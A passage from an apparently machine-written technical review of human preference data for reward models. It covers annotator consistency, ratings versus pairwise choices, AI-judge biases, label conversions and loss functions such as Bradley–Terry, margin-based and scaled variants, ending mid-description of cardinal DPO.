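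Ratings can be very repeatable. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. After a long delay, they rated some pairs again with the responses swapped, and every new rating was within one point of the old one. Two random ratings would be that close only about half the time. Different people agreed much less, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37 for overall similarity, so each person used the scale fairly consistently but differently from the others. However, these ratings measured similarity rather than preference, and there is no obvious reason for similarity to depend on which response comes first.

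Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found much larger swings in two existing datasets. They searched PRISM, the collection of conversations that Broukhim and colleagues also used, for people who had rated an identical reply more than once. One person rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the person had no real opinion about a greeting but gave a number because the task required one. That is plausible, but the person may also have judged the greeting against other replies they had just seen, as range–frequency theory predicts. The example is one of 44 that Ghafouri and colleagues selected because the ratings differed by at least 15 points, so it doesn't show how common such differences are. The paper's estimates for near-duplicates in PRISM range from 20% in one table to 55% in another.

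In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful different requests to a chatbot are. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent apart from wording, and compared the ratings each person gave to the two requests in a pair.

| Subject of the two requests | Average ratings | Within 15 points | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
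| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 89.0% | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 63.3% | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 58.2% | 24.2% |

Overall, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. For the app, some people's ratings rose and others fell, and the changes nearly cancelled out, so averaging over enough people would give a stable result. For the reactor, one wording was rated almost 15 points higher on average, and adding raters would not remove that gap. The Goldman Sachs requests were so harmless that most ratings were close to zero, which left little room for large differences.

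Three pairs are too few to show how much wording matters in general. One researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and a reader could disagree. For example, the more alarming reactor request mentions ignoring alarms, while the other describes maximising power output. People rated how harmful the requests were rather than how good the responses were, so the 16.7% is not an error rate for ordinary reward-model ratings.

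### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether removing unreliable annotators would improve the harm ratings. They sorted requests into themes, such as privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation expected if the same person's ratings were grouped at random, and counted a high ratio as inconsistency.

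Annotators who were more consistent than the median rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the rest. Removing the less consistent annotators would raise the overall average by less than that, although the paper's abstract presents the 13.2-point gap as the effect of filtering. If the two groups are the same size, the overall average lies halfway between them, so filtering would raise it by about 6.6 points.

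Filtering also changed some verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and called a request harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Using only the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 requests according to the appendix, but on 18.6% of requests according to the main text. Using only the less consistent half changed 11. Some verdicts would probably change with any smaller group of annotators, so a random half would be a useful comparison.

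A larger problem is that their measure doesn't test whether people repeat their answers. Suppose an annotator rates a question about a company's public address at 5 and a request for help stalking someone at 95. Both concern privacy, so the annotator looks inconsistent, even if they would give the same ratings every time. Someone who rates both at 90 looks more consistent but is paying less attention to the difference. Filtering by this measure could therefore remove annotators who make careful distinctions and keep those who treat a whole subject as harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether this filtering improves reward models.

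Repeating some of the questions is a better way to find unreliable annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and estimate that this would add 5% to the cost of a typical project. It would catch annotators who answer at random, but not those who are consistently biased.

### Irrelevant features and AI judges

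Comparing two responses side by side can draw attention to a difference that shouldn't matter, as with the sentences about green leaves. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this in four AI judges from the Llama and Qwen families. They recorded which of two responses each judge preferred, then rewrote the losing response to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked the judge to choose again.

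The judges switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of cases when they chose between the two, but in only 9% when they scored each response from 1 to 7. The gap was similar for all three kinds of rewriting and for both small and large models. Response order does not explain the gap, because Tripathi and colleagues showed the judges every pair in both orders and combined the results.

In another test, both responses followed all the formatting instructions, but one had an added feature, such as an assertive tone. The judges had to assess only how well the responses followed the instructions, so the right answer was a tie. They gave the two responses identical scores 85% to 93% of the time, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues) also found that AI judges' preference for long and authoritative answers was stronger in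 comparisons than in separate scores.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found the same tendency to pick a winner in two OpenAI models. Their average scores for two good responses differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, yet they usually picked a winner with some consistency. When each comparison was repeated 50 times, an average of 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict. This share was above 20% on more than a quarter of the questions.

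A low flip rate doesn't mean that scores are more accurate. A judge that gave every response a 6 would have a flip rate of zero but couldn't identify the better response. Yang and colleagues had eight AI models judge the legal documents from their experiment, and all eight identified the higher-quality document more often by comparing documents than by scoring them with a rubric. The better documents were nearly always longer, though, so a bias towards wordy answers would have helped the models choose correctly when comparing.

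### Does the result carry over to people?

Tripathi and colleagues found that AI judges are more easily distracted when they choose than when they rate, but they did not test people, and the evidence on whether the same is true of people is mixed. People do respond to irrelevant style, and Tripathi and colleagues cite earlier work in which assertive wording influenced human judgements. The lawyers' choices also partly followed length, but there is no matching test for their rubric scores.

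Other evidence points in the opposite direction, with ratings following style more than choices did. Bansal and colleagues describe a comparison in which people rated the denser response higher but chose the more accurate one. This is only one example, but it fits Hsee's evaluability hypothesis, since an error can be easier to notice when there is a second answer to compare.

AI judges may also be a poor model for people because of how they score. Tripathi and colleagues calculated each score from the probabilities the model assigned to all seven points on the scale, and the model had no memory of earlier responses. A person's rating varies from one occasion to the next and can depend on what came before. People might therefore change their order of preference more than 9% of the time when they rate, even without added distraction.

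Researchers could test this fairly simply by adding an assertive tone to the weaker response in each pair, leaving the facts unchanged, and having people either choose between the responses or rate them. Some people would need to judge the original pairs twice, because otherwise researchers would mistake ordinary noise for distraction by the tone. If choices changed more than ratings did, after allowing for the noise in each, the result would carry over.

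### The annotator's state

People may also judge differently when they are tired, stressed or upset by what they have been reading. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, put this into the Bradley–Terry model by letting a response's score depend on the annotator's state, s:

P(A preferred to B in state s) = σ(r_A,s − r_B,s)

The data then reflect the average of these probabilities across the annotators' states. If the states vary at random around a normal one, their effects mostly average out, but they don't if many annotators are under the same kind of strain.

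Suppose response A is more informative and response B is more comforting. Rested annotators give A a lead of 1 and choose it 73% of the time. Strained annotators give B a lead of 0.5, so they choose A 38% of the time. If a fifth of the judgements come from strained annotators, A's overall win rate is 66%, and a reward model would learn a lead for A of about 0.67 instead of 1.

Checks on agreement would not reveal whether strain leads people to prefer comforting responses, because people under the same strain may agree with one another. Randomising the order doesn't help either, since they would prefer the comforting response wherever it appears. Researchers would need to have people judge the same pairs under different conditions, such as early and late in a shift, and to record their working hours and what they had read before. Public datasets rarely include this information.

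Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose this hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but have not measured the effect. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content, not from those who compare ordinary chatbot responses. The same companies may employ people for both jobs, so strain from one could affect judgements in the other. The argument applies equally to ratings, where a shared state could also make everyone harsher or more lenient. Lowering every rating by the same amount would not change the winner of each pair, but it would make ratings from different weeks hard to combine.

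## Collection practice: how judgements become training targets

Developers who train a reward model decide what to ask annotators, which answers to keep, and what label or number each answer becomes. Two teams could turn the same judgements into different training targets.

### What developers asked annotators to do

In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors watched two short clips of a video game or a simulated robot and picked the one "in which better things happen", taking three to five seconds to answer. The researchers also defined "better" for each task, so the contractors were applying a rule as much as stating a preference. For example, a hopping robot should above all move to the right, and its height mattered only as a tiebreaker.

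Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT's annotators gave each response an overall rating from 1 to 7 and then ranked all the responses to the prompt. OpenAI trained the reward model on the rankings alone. But someone who has just rated one response 6 and another 4 will probably rank them in that order, so the rankings may reflect how people rate as well as how they compare. The instructions told annotators to put helpfulness first when labelling training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same person could prefer different responses in the two stages.

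Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They picked one to continue from and rated how strongly they preferred it, using a scale that Lambert describes as having eight points and no midpoint. Anthropic let workers use their own idea of helpfulness, and they agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the *more* harmful of the two. Using these choices to train a harmless chatbot means treating the other response as the preferred one, which assumes that workers would have picked it if asked for the less harmful response.

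For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators marked the response they preferred as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Ratings were less common, although Google used them for its LaMDA chatbot. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) also collected ratings, on sliders from 1 to 100. Participants answered a survey about themselves and their preferences, then wrote their own prompts and rated the responses as the conversation went on. Researchers can therefore study whose ratings they are using.

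These datasets and the models trained on them are now out of date. Current practice is harder to describe because, Lambert writes, as of 2026 nobody has released an open model together with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He names Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference as the largest recent human-labelled releases. The table compares the older datasets with three newer research datasets from earlier sections.

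| Data | Task | Ties | Judges per item | Use of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games and robots, 2017 (history) | Pick the better of two clips | Allowed | One | A tie gives each clip half a win; "can't tell" dropped |
| InstructGPT, 2022 (history) | Rate 1–7, then rank four to nine responses | Encouraged | Mostly one | Rankings split into pairs; ties dropped |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 (history) | Graded choice | No midpoint | One | Weakest preferences dropped; the rest become plain wins |
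| Llama 2, 2023 (history) | Graded choice, four strengths | "Unsure" shares the weakest level | One | Winner, plus a margin for strength |
| PRISM, 2023 (history) | Rate 1–100 | Equal ratings possible | One | Ratings stay linked to the person |
| *Artificial Hivemind*, 2025 | Rate 1–5, or graded choice | Equal ratings possible | 25 for each task | Tests of reward models |
| *JudgmentBench*, 2026 | Pick the better document, or score with a rubric | None in choices | About 17 for choices | Lawyers' answers pooled for evaluation |
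| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 2026 | Five-point comparison | Allowed | One | Only "much better" answers kept for training |

Researchers used the datasets with many judges per item to test models. The training datasets mostly had one judge per item, which is cheaper and is hard to avoid in a live conversation, where one person decides how the conversation continues.

### What the conversions lose

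#### Ratings into pairs

Developers can turn ratings into choices by treating the higher-rated response as the winner. A 7 against a 1 then counts the same as a 7 against a 6. Developers drop pairs with equal ratings because they have no winner, which would remove 41% of the pairs in Bansal and colleagues' data. The conversion also discards how good the responses were overall, since developers drop two equally rated responses whether both are excellent or both are useless.

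Lambert describes a simple method used for UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated ratings. It pairs the highest-rated response with a random lower-rated one. Suppose four responses have ratings of 7, 5, 5 and 2. Five of the six possible pairs have a winner, but this method keeps only one, and it never pairs a 5 with the 2. The reward model therefore gets no direct evidence about how to order mediocre and bad responses.

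#### Rankings into pairs

A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, but these are not 36 separate judgements. If an annotator mistakenly puts the best response last, eight of the pairs are wrong. A ranking also can't contain a cycle, so it hides any inconsistency that judging each pair separately would have revealed. The pairs don't record how far apart two responses were ranked, so first against second gets the same kind of label as first against ninth.

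When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the overlap between pairs caused the reward model to overfit after a single pass, meaning that it fitted the training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and dividing the loss by the number of pairs, so that a ranking of nine responses counts no more than a ranking of four.

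#### Graded choices into wins

Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight. Dropping them changes the distances between responses, even though they are little help in telling which response is better. Suppose 100 people compare A with B. Sixty clearly prefer A, ten clearly prefer B, and thirty have a weak preference, split evenly between the two. If all the answers count, A wins 75% of the time and the Bradley–Terry gap is log 3, or 1.10. Without the weak preferences, A wins 60 out of 70 and the gap grows to log 6, or 1.79.

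Christiano and colleagues' rule for ties avoids this. If the 30 undecided people had called a tie, each response would get 15 wins from them, and the gap would still be 1.10.

Anthropic checked the score gaps from a reward model trained on helpfulness data and found that they predicted very accurately how often people would prefer each response. But the test choices had gone through the same filter, so the check doesn't show that the gaps would be right for all comparisons.

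Labels that record how strongly annotators preferred a response contain information that win/loss labels leave out. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the helpfulness reward model in *Llama 2* scored the preferred response higher in 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs, 67.5% of the "better" pairs, 60.9% of the "slightly better" pairs and 54.7% of the pairs with the weakest preference. The low accuracy on close pairs could come from inconsistent annotators as much as from the model.

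#### Several judges into a majority

A majority label from three judges doesn't record whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1, and it also widens the estimated gap between two responses. If each judge independently picks response A 60% of the time, the majority picks it 64.8% of the time, which raises the Bradley–Terry gap from 0.41 to 0.61. If each judge picks A 90% of the time, the majority picks it 97.2% of the time, and the gap grows from 2.20 to 3.55. A developer who mixes single judgements with majority labels is therefore combining data on two different scales.

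Using the share of votes avoids this. For a 2–1 vote, the loss can count A as the winner with a weight of two thirds and B with a weight of one third. The loss is then lowest when A's reward is higher than B's by log 2, or about 0.69.

#### Choices into a score for each item

Developers can also use a limited number of judgements on the most informative pairs. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated judgements of 100 items with known values. Comparing every pair took 4,950 judgements, and scores based on counting wins had a correlation of about 0.96 with the true values. Their best method did better with fewer judgements by choosing pairs whose outcome was hard to predict.

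It is unclear how many fewer judgements this method needs. The paper reports a ninefold saving in one place, but elsewhere gives an average of just under 2,500 judgements, which is only half as many. The simulation also had no position effects, which matter most in the close pairs this method tends to select. And it scored a fixed set of items, whereas a reward model has to score new responses.

### Three judges and two winners

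Suppose three people rate two answers to a question about painkillers from 1 to 7. Answer A is better written but recommends too high a dose. Two of them miss the error and slightly prefer A, but the third, a pharmacist, notices it.

| | Rating of A | Rating of B | Choice | Judge's usual average and spread | Standardised A | Standardised B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 6 | 5 | A | 5 ± 0.5 | +2 | 0 |
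| Judge 2 | 5 | 4 | A | 4 ± 0.5 | +2 | 0 |
| Pharmacist | 2 | 6 | B | 4 ± 2 | −1 | +1 |
| Combined | 4.3 | 5.0 | A, by 2 to 1 | | +1.0 | +0.3 |

B has the higher mean rating but A wins the vote, because the pharmacist's strong dislike of A lowers A's mean but counts as only one vote. Using the mean is safer here, but it would also give extra weight to a judge who rated A at 2 because they dislike bullet points.

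Standardising changes the winner again. For each rating, the developer subtracts the judge's usual average and divides by the judge's usual spread (the standard deviation of their ratings):

standardised rating = (rating − judge's average) / judge's spread

The first two judges' scores usually stay close to their averages, so their one-point preferences for A each become two units. The pharmacist's four-point preference for B also becomes two units, so A wins.

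Standardising makes sense if people perceive similar differences but use the numbers differently, as they apparently did when giving magnitude estimates for sentences. In this example, however, the pharmacist's ratings may vary more because the pharmacist notices more errors, in which case standardising removes useful information. Standardising also requires judges to have seen items of similar quality. In PRISM, people rated responses to their own prompts, so a low average could come from a harsh judge or from difficult prompts. Comparing ratings only within a single conversation avoids that problem but gives no common scale across conversations.

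### Losses and the distances they assume

#### Squared error for ratings

Let y be a response's rating, usually after rescaling, and r the reward model's score. The regression loss is

loss = (r − y)²

If a response has several ratings, the score with the lowest loss is their mean. Training this way therefore has the same effect as averaging the judges' ratings, even if the developer keeps them separate.

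The loss for training on ratings treats the steps of the rating scale as equal, so predicting 2 for a response rated 1 is penalized as much as predicting 7 for one rated 6. It also treats a 6 as meaning the same thing from every judge and for every prompt, so a poem and a piece of code that are both rated 6 have the same target score. If raters are stricter about code than about poetry, the model will learn to score code lower. The Bradley–Terry loss does not require judgements to be comparable across prompts.

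Christiano and colleagues found that training with squared error worked much worse than training on comparisons in their robot tasks, even when they replaced human ratings with the simulator's true rewards. This was probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. In the Atari games, where they in effect kept only the sign of each reward, neither method was consistently better.

#### A margin for stronger preferences

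To use strength labels, developers can subtract a margin, m, from the winner's lead in the Bradley–Terry loss, as Meta did for Llama 2:

loss = −log σ(r_A − r_B − m)

Suppose m is 0 for the weakest preferences, 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "significantly better". If A's score leads by 2, the loss is 0.13, 0.31, 0.69 or 1.31 respectively, so training pushes the scores apart harder when the stated preference is stronger.

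These margins could separate the misspelling from the dangerous dose. People pick the better answer 90% of the time in both cases, so the ordinary loss gives both a reward gap of 2.2. Suppose everyone, including the 10% who pick the worse answer, marks the spelling difference as slight and the dose difference as significant. With the margins added, the loss is lowest at a gap of 3.1 for the spelling and 5.1 for the dose.

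With the margin added, the scores no longer predict choices. Read as Bradley–Terry scores, these gaps imply win rates of 96% and 99%, not 90%. The margin adds an annotator's sense of how much better a response is, the kind of answer Stevens wanted, to a scale whose unit is judgement noise. The data don't show that "significantly better" is worth 3 of those units, or that each label adds the same distance. The developer picks the values and assumes that all annotators mean the same thing by the labels.

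Like the ordinary loss, the version with a margin sets no upper limit on the reward gap when annotators are unanimous. Other losses estimate the boundaries between the labels from the data, or use the amounts people say they would pay.

Reward model scores may follow human ratings fairly well even when the model is trained with a plain choice loss. To check its reward models, Meta had three annotators rate responses from 1 to 7, and *Llama 2* reports that the scores were well calibrated against people's judgements. This supports using the score for a single response, but good overall calibration is only weak evidence that any particular gap between scores is the right size.

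#### An allowance for careless answers

Christiano and colleagues changed the choice model in another way, by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time:

P(A preferred to B) = 0.05 + 0.9 σ(r_A − r_B)

B now has at least a 5% chance of being chosen however far A leads, so one careless click can't force the scores of two very different items together. Psychophysicists make a similar allowance for lapses of attention. The allowance also widens the gap in scores that a 90% win rate implies, from 2.2 to 2.8, because the formula attributes some of B's wins to carelessness. The 10% rate of careless choices is an assumption, and a developer who chose 5% would get different gaps from the same choices.

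### Changing people's answers to fit the model

Developers usually try to find a model that fits people's choices. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead tried to change how people choose so that their choices would fit the model.

People compared pairs of short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. Each move subtracted points, each coin added one, and reaching the destination added 50. Under the *partial return* model, people prefer the path that collects more points. Under the *regret* model, they prefer the path that is closer to the best possible play. The predictions can differ because a vehicle that turns away from the destination to collect a coin may have more points so far than one that drives straight towards it, even though driving straight is the better decision.

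The researchers either showed people the relevant quantity for each path, trained them to calculate it, or only reworded the question. The usual question was "Which path do you prefer?" The reworded versions asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", to encourage partial return, or which reflected "better decision-making", to encourage regret. The table gives the share of choices that matched each model, first for the control group and then for the group whose task had changed.

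| Change | People per group | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity shown on screen | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| New question only | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing people the quantity had a large effect, but it requires the true reward, which developers don't have. Training people worked well for partial return and less well for regret, perhaps because they already tended to choose by regret and found it tiring to calculate. The wording of the question can also matter, but its effect is hard to predict. Rewording it raised the match with partial return by 10 percentage points but did nothing for regret, although the paper's summary table marks the regret result as a move in the intended direction. In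 a version of the game with random teleportation, a question designed to encourage a third model significantly moved choices towards regret instead.

The small groups make these estimates uncertain. The statistical tests for training and wording treat hundreds of choices as independent observations, although they came from nine or ten people per group. The researchers also replaced participants who failed attention and comprehension checks. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret, so the remaining participants may have differed in more than their training.

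A more basic objection is that the method shapes the data it is supposed to improve. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people express their preferences without changing what they value. But people trained on partial return then had to say which path had "the highest score so far", which is an arithmetic question. When asked how often they agreed with the rule, from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"), this group averaged 4.2, against 6.3 for people trained on regret. A better fit can therefore mean that annotators followed a rule they only partly accepted.

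The best defence is that the changed data often produced better results. In eight of ten comparisons, the learned rewards led to near-optimal play more often than rewards learned from the control group's choices, though the researchers judged this by eye from graphs. In two of those eight, people's choices matched the target model slightly less often than the control group's, so a better fit probably doesn't explain the improvement. In another comparison, training people on partial return made their choices fit much better but produced poor rewards. The researchers attribute this partly to a lack of pairs in which one path ended early, and adding 50 artificial examples helped.

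The researchers could check the results because they had invented the game's scoring. Developers who train annotators to judge chatbot responses have no true score to check against, so they can't easily tell whether a better fit means better data or just annotators who are better at following their training. The two models of choice also make the same predictions when people judge only one response at a time, as they do in most chatbot training, so the experiments are more relevant to long conversations and tasks with many steps.

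Developers were shaping annotators' choices long before this experiment. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues told contractors to judge only events they "actually witness in the clip" and to ignore how the player had got into its situation. These instructions almost exactly matched the assumption behind their reward model, that people compare the total reward within each clip.

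## Training experiments: which judgements make better reward models

Bansal and colleagues tested whether ratings or choices lead to a better chatbot by training one reward model on each. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca-7B responses to each of 553 new prompts. People then judged these answers against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, either by choosing between the two or by rating each one. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate, compared with picking one of the 64 responses at random.

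| How people judged the answers | Gain from the choice-trained model | Gain from the rating-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 11.2 | 5.3 |
| Ratings | 4.3 | 5.0 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each judging method favours the reward model trained on the same kind of judgement. Only the first row gives much support for this, because the gap of 5.9 percentage points between its gains is about twice the gap's standard error. With 553 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so gains of 4.3 and 5.0 are too close to distinguish. A safer reading is that people choosing between answers preferred those from the choice-trained model, while people rating answers saw no clear difference.

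However, GPT-3.5-Turbo rather than people supplied all the training labels for both reward models, because human labels were too expensive to collect on that scale. It produced 24,600 ratings for $150 and 46,500 comparisons for $600. Bansal and colleagues ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the responses, and recorded a tie if the verdict changed. They dropped the ties, which were nearly half of the comparisons. So the choice data had passed a consistency check that the ratings had not, which could explain some of the choice-trained model's lead. The difference in loss functions is a less likely explanation, since the mismatch between ways of judging remained when they converted the ratings into pairs before training.

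### The same responses, rated and compared

Wang and colleagues used human labels to run a closer comparison for HelpSteer2-Preference. Annotators saw a prompt with two responses and rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better response and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not rate them as tied.

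The two kinds of label agreed closely. Preference strength had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, and 93.4% of the strongest preferences came with a rating difference of 3 or 4 points. Bansal and colleagues' experiment found near-chance agreement, but here the same people gave both judgements in one sitting, with both responses in view. The choices also captured differences that the ratings missed, as annotators preferred one response overall in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

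Some of the consistency came from filtering. Three to five people judged most pairs, and Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar preferences for each. They dropped the pair if these three were still far apart or averaged out to no preference, which left 6,766 pairs for training. Removing outlying answers necessarily increased agreement between annotators, which rose from 0.49 to 0.88 on a weighted version of Cohen's kappa.

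Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 response pairs with a known better response. The table gives the models' average accuracy across four categories. The last column is for models trained first on the helpfulness ratings and then on the choices.

| Training labels and loss | Trained from scratch | Trained on ratings first |
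|---|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness, squared error | 93.0% | – |
| Ratings of all five qualities, squared error | 92.4% | – |
| Choices, winner only | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Choices, margin for strength | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Choices, loss multiplied by strength | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The best rating-trained and choice-trained models differed by only 0.3 points, less than the sampling error on a test of this size. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters little as long as training uses all the information in them. Their results for the combined models fit this conclusion. Training a model first on ratings and then only on which response won lowered accuracy from 93.0% to 92.7%. Accuracy rose only when the loss also used the strength of each preference in the right way.

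The loss that worked best, which Wang and colleagues call Scaled Bradley–Terry, multiplies the usual loss by the strength m, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better":

loss = −m log σ(r_A − r_B)

A strong preference therefore counts as much as three slight ones. This differs from a margin, which requires a wider gap for every strong preference. Suppose 90% of people prefer the correct spelling, and everyone marks the difference as slight. The best gap is log 9, or 2.2, as before. Suppose 90% also prefer the safe painkiller dose and mark it as much better, while the other 10% slightly prefer the dangerous one. The votes now count 27 to 1, and the best gap grows to log 27, or 3.3. If the 10% had also marked their choice as much better, the gap would have stayed at 2.2, though those pairs would still count more in training.

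Besides accuracy, the models differ in whether their scores have a fixed meaning. The rating-trained model's scores usually stay between 0 and 4 and keep the meaning of the original ratings, so a developer can discard every response that scores below 3. The best choice-trained model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and had no fixed meaning.

A point or two of accuracy may also matter less than the choice of reinforcement-learning algorithm. After a further adjustment raised the combined model's accuracy to 94.1%, Wang and colleagues used it to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with two such algorithms. The chatbot's score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts graded by an AI judge, rose from 55.7 to 58.6 with one algorithm and to 85.0 with the other.

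### Newer comparisons

A more recent test with human labels, in image generation, favoured ratings. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, trained one reward model on scores from 1 to 5 and another on choices between two images, then used each to train an image generator. The generator trained with the rating-based model made images with finer texture and fewer faults, and the researchers adopted ratings for the whole system. They think scores helped because they show how good an image is, not just which of two is better.

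The evidence is a handful of sample images, with no count of how often people preferred each version. The instructions also differed. Raters scored visual quality and realism, while people making forced choices had to consider first whether an image matched its prompt, then whether it was distorted, and only then its texture and beauty. That difference alone could lead a generator trained on the ratings to produce better-looking images.

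Other recent projects use one kind of label without testing the alternative. *SoliReward* (2025), which covers video, argues that choices force people to break ties between similar videos, and that ratings are noisy near the boundary between one score and the next. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), scientists rated research hypotheses, and the researchers turned the ratings into pairs for a Bradley–Terry model. They paired only hypotheses that the same scientist had rated, so they never compared a lenient scientist's 4 with a strict scientist's 3.

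*TrustRoboReward* (2026) found that a reward model for robots matched human ratings better when it compared two attempts at a task (a correlation of 0.55) than when it scored one attempt at a time (0.42). This supports having a trained reward model compare attempts, but it doesn't show that people should compare attempts when they label training data.

### When the right order is enough

Ratings should have the advantage of showing how far apart responses are, but some uses of a reward model don't need that information. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that a developer who only wants the best of several responses can use any scores that rank them correctly.

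They tested this with a method that labels each response "won" or "lost" and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the prompt and that response alone. The method does not model the gap between two responses. A response's score is the logarithm of its predicted odds of winning. A good response will sometimes lose to a better one, but over many examples good responses win more often, so their scores should be higher.

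Sun and colleagues compared this classifier with the Bradley–Terry model in more than 12,000 training runs, using each reward model to pick the best of 500 responses. The classifier usually did better, and its advantage grew as the labels became less reliable, but the Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

The labels came from existing reward models instead of people, with errors added. The chance of a correct label rose with the gap in quality along a logistic curve, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Even though this assumption held, the model had no general advantage in picking good responses. Human choices would fit the assumption less well, which further weakens the argument that best-of-n requires Bradley–Terry distances.

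Sun and colleagues also tried comparing responses to different prompts. Reward models trained on these comparisons selected better responses, especially when the responses to a single prompt were very similar. Such comparisons could help make up for the lack of a common scale across prompts. But the annotators were simulated with a reward model, which already scores every response on one scale. People may have no consistent way to judge whether a poem is better than a piece of code.

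Knowing the order of responses from worst to best isn't enough when a chatbot has to get worse at one thing to get better at another. Suppose one version of a chatbot scores 5 on each of two prompts, and another scores 9 and 0. The first has the higher total, 10 to 9. Squaring the scores keeps the responses in the same order, but the totals become 50 and 81, so the second version now has the higher total.

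### Trade-offs between prompts

Whitfill and Slocum built their impossibility proof on this kind of trade-off. For example, two possible chatbots might differ on two prompts, with the first giving a safer answer to a medical question and the second writing a better birthday message. Two developers agree on the better response to each prompt, so their choice data are identical. But one runs a health service and wants the first chatbot, while the other sells greetings cards and wants the second. An algorithm that receives only the winners has to select the same chatbot for both, so it will be wrong for one of them. More choice data would not help, because the developers agree about every pair.

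The proof depends on a limited set of possible chatbots. If a single chatbot could give both the safer medical answer and the better birthday message, both developers would want it, and knowing which response won each comparison would be enough to find it. Best-of-n works this way because it picks each response separately, so the theorem is compatible with Sun and colleagues' argument. The theorem matters for training that changes the chatbot, where improving one kind of answer can make another worse. It doesn't show how often choices lead to the wrong trade-off.

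Ratings don't automatically solve the problem either. An improvement from 2 to 4 looks the same on a medical question as on a birthday message, unless raters have used the scale to express how much each improvement matters. Whitfill and Slocum instead want a scale on which an improvement of 5 is worth exactly as much as five improvements of 1.

### Paying for a better answer

Whitfill and Slocum ask annotators to pick the better of two responses, then enter the most they would pay to get it instead of the other one. They prove that if these amounts reflect true values and cover all possible pairs, training on them will find the best available chatbot. The amounts need a common unit across prompts but no common zero.

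Five annotators, some undergraduates and some experienced freelancers, made more than 25,000 judgements. The responses they compared came from Anthropic's assistant data and Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The annotators reported that stating how strongly they preferred a response took only 6% to 10% longer than just choosing one. One pair with a strong preference contained a full answer about data structures and an error message. One with a weak preference contained two accurate explanations of "nuclear family".

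The payments were hypothetical, and Whitfill and Slocum rely on earlier research in which hypothetical and real payments did not differ greatly. They also had some annotators value improvements relative to a reference improvement assigned a value of 1, so part of the dataset is closer to magnitude estimation than to prices.

#### Whether the amounts contain information

To test the amounts, Whitfill and Slocum used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs without a separate reward model. DPO treats the chatbot itself as the scorer. A response's score is β log(p / p₀), where p is the probability that the chatbot now gives the response, p₀ is the probability before training, and β is a setting that the developer picks. Ordinary DPO puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry loss. Their version, *cardinal DPO*, uses the squared difference between the gap in scores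 and the amount of money, w:

loss = (score gap − w)²

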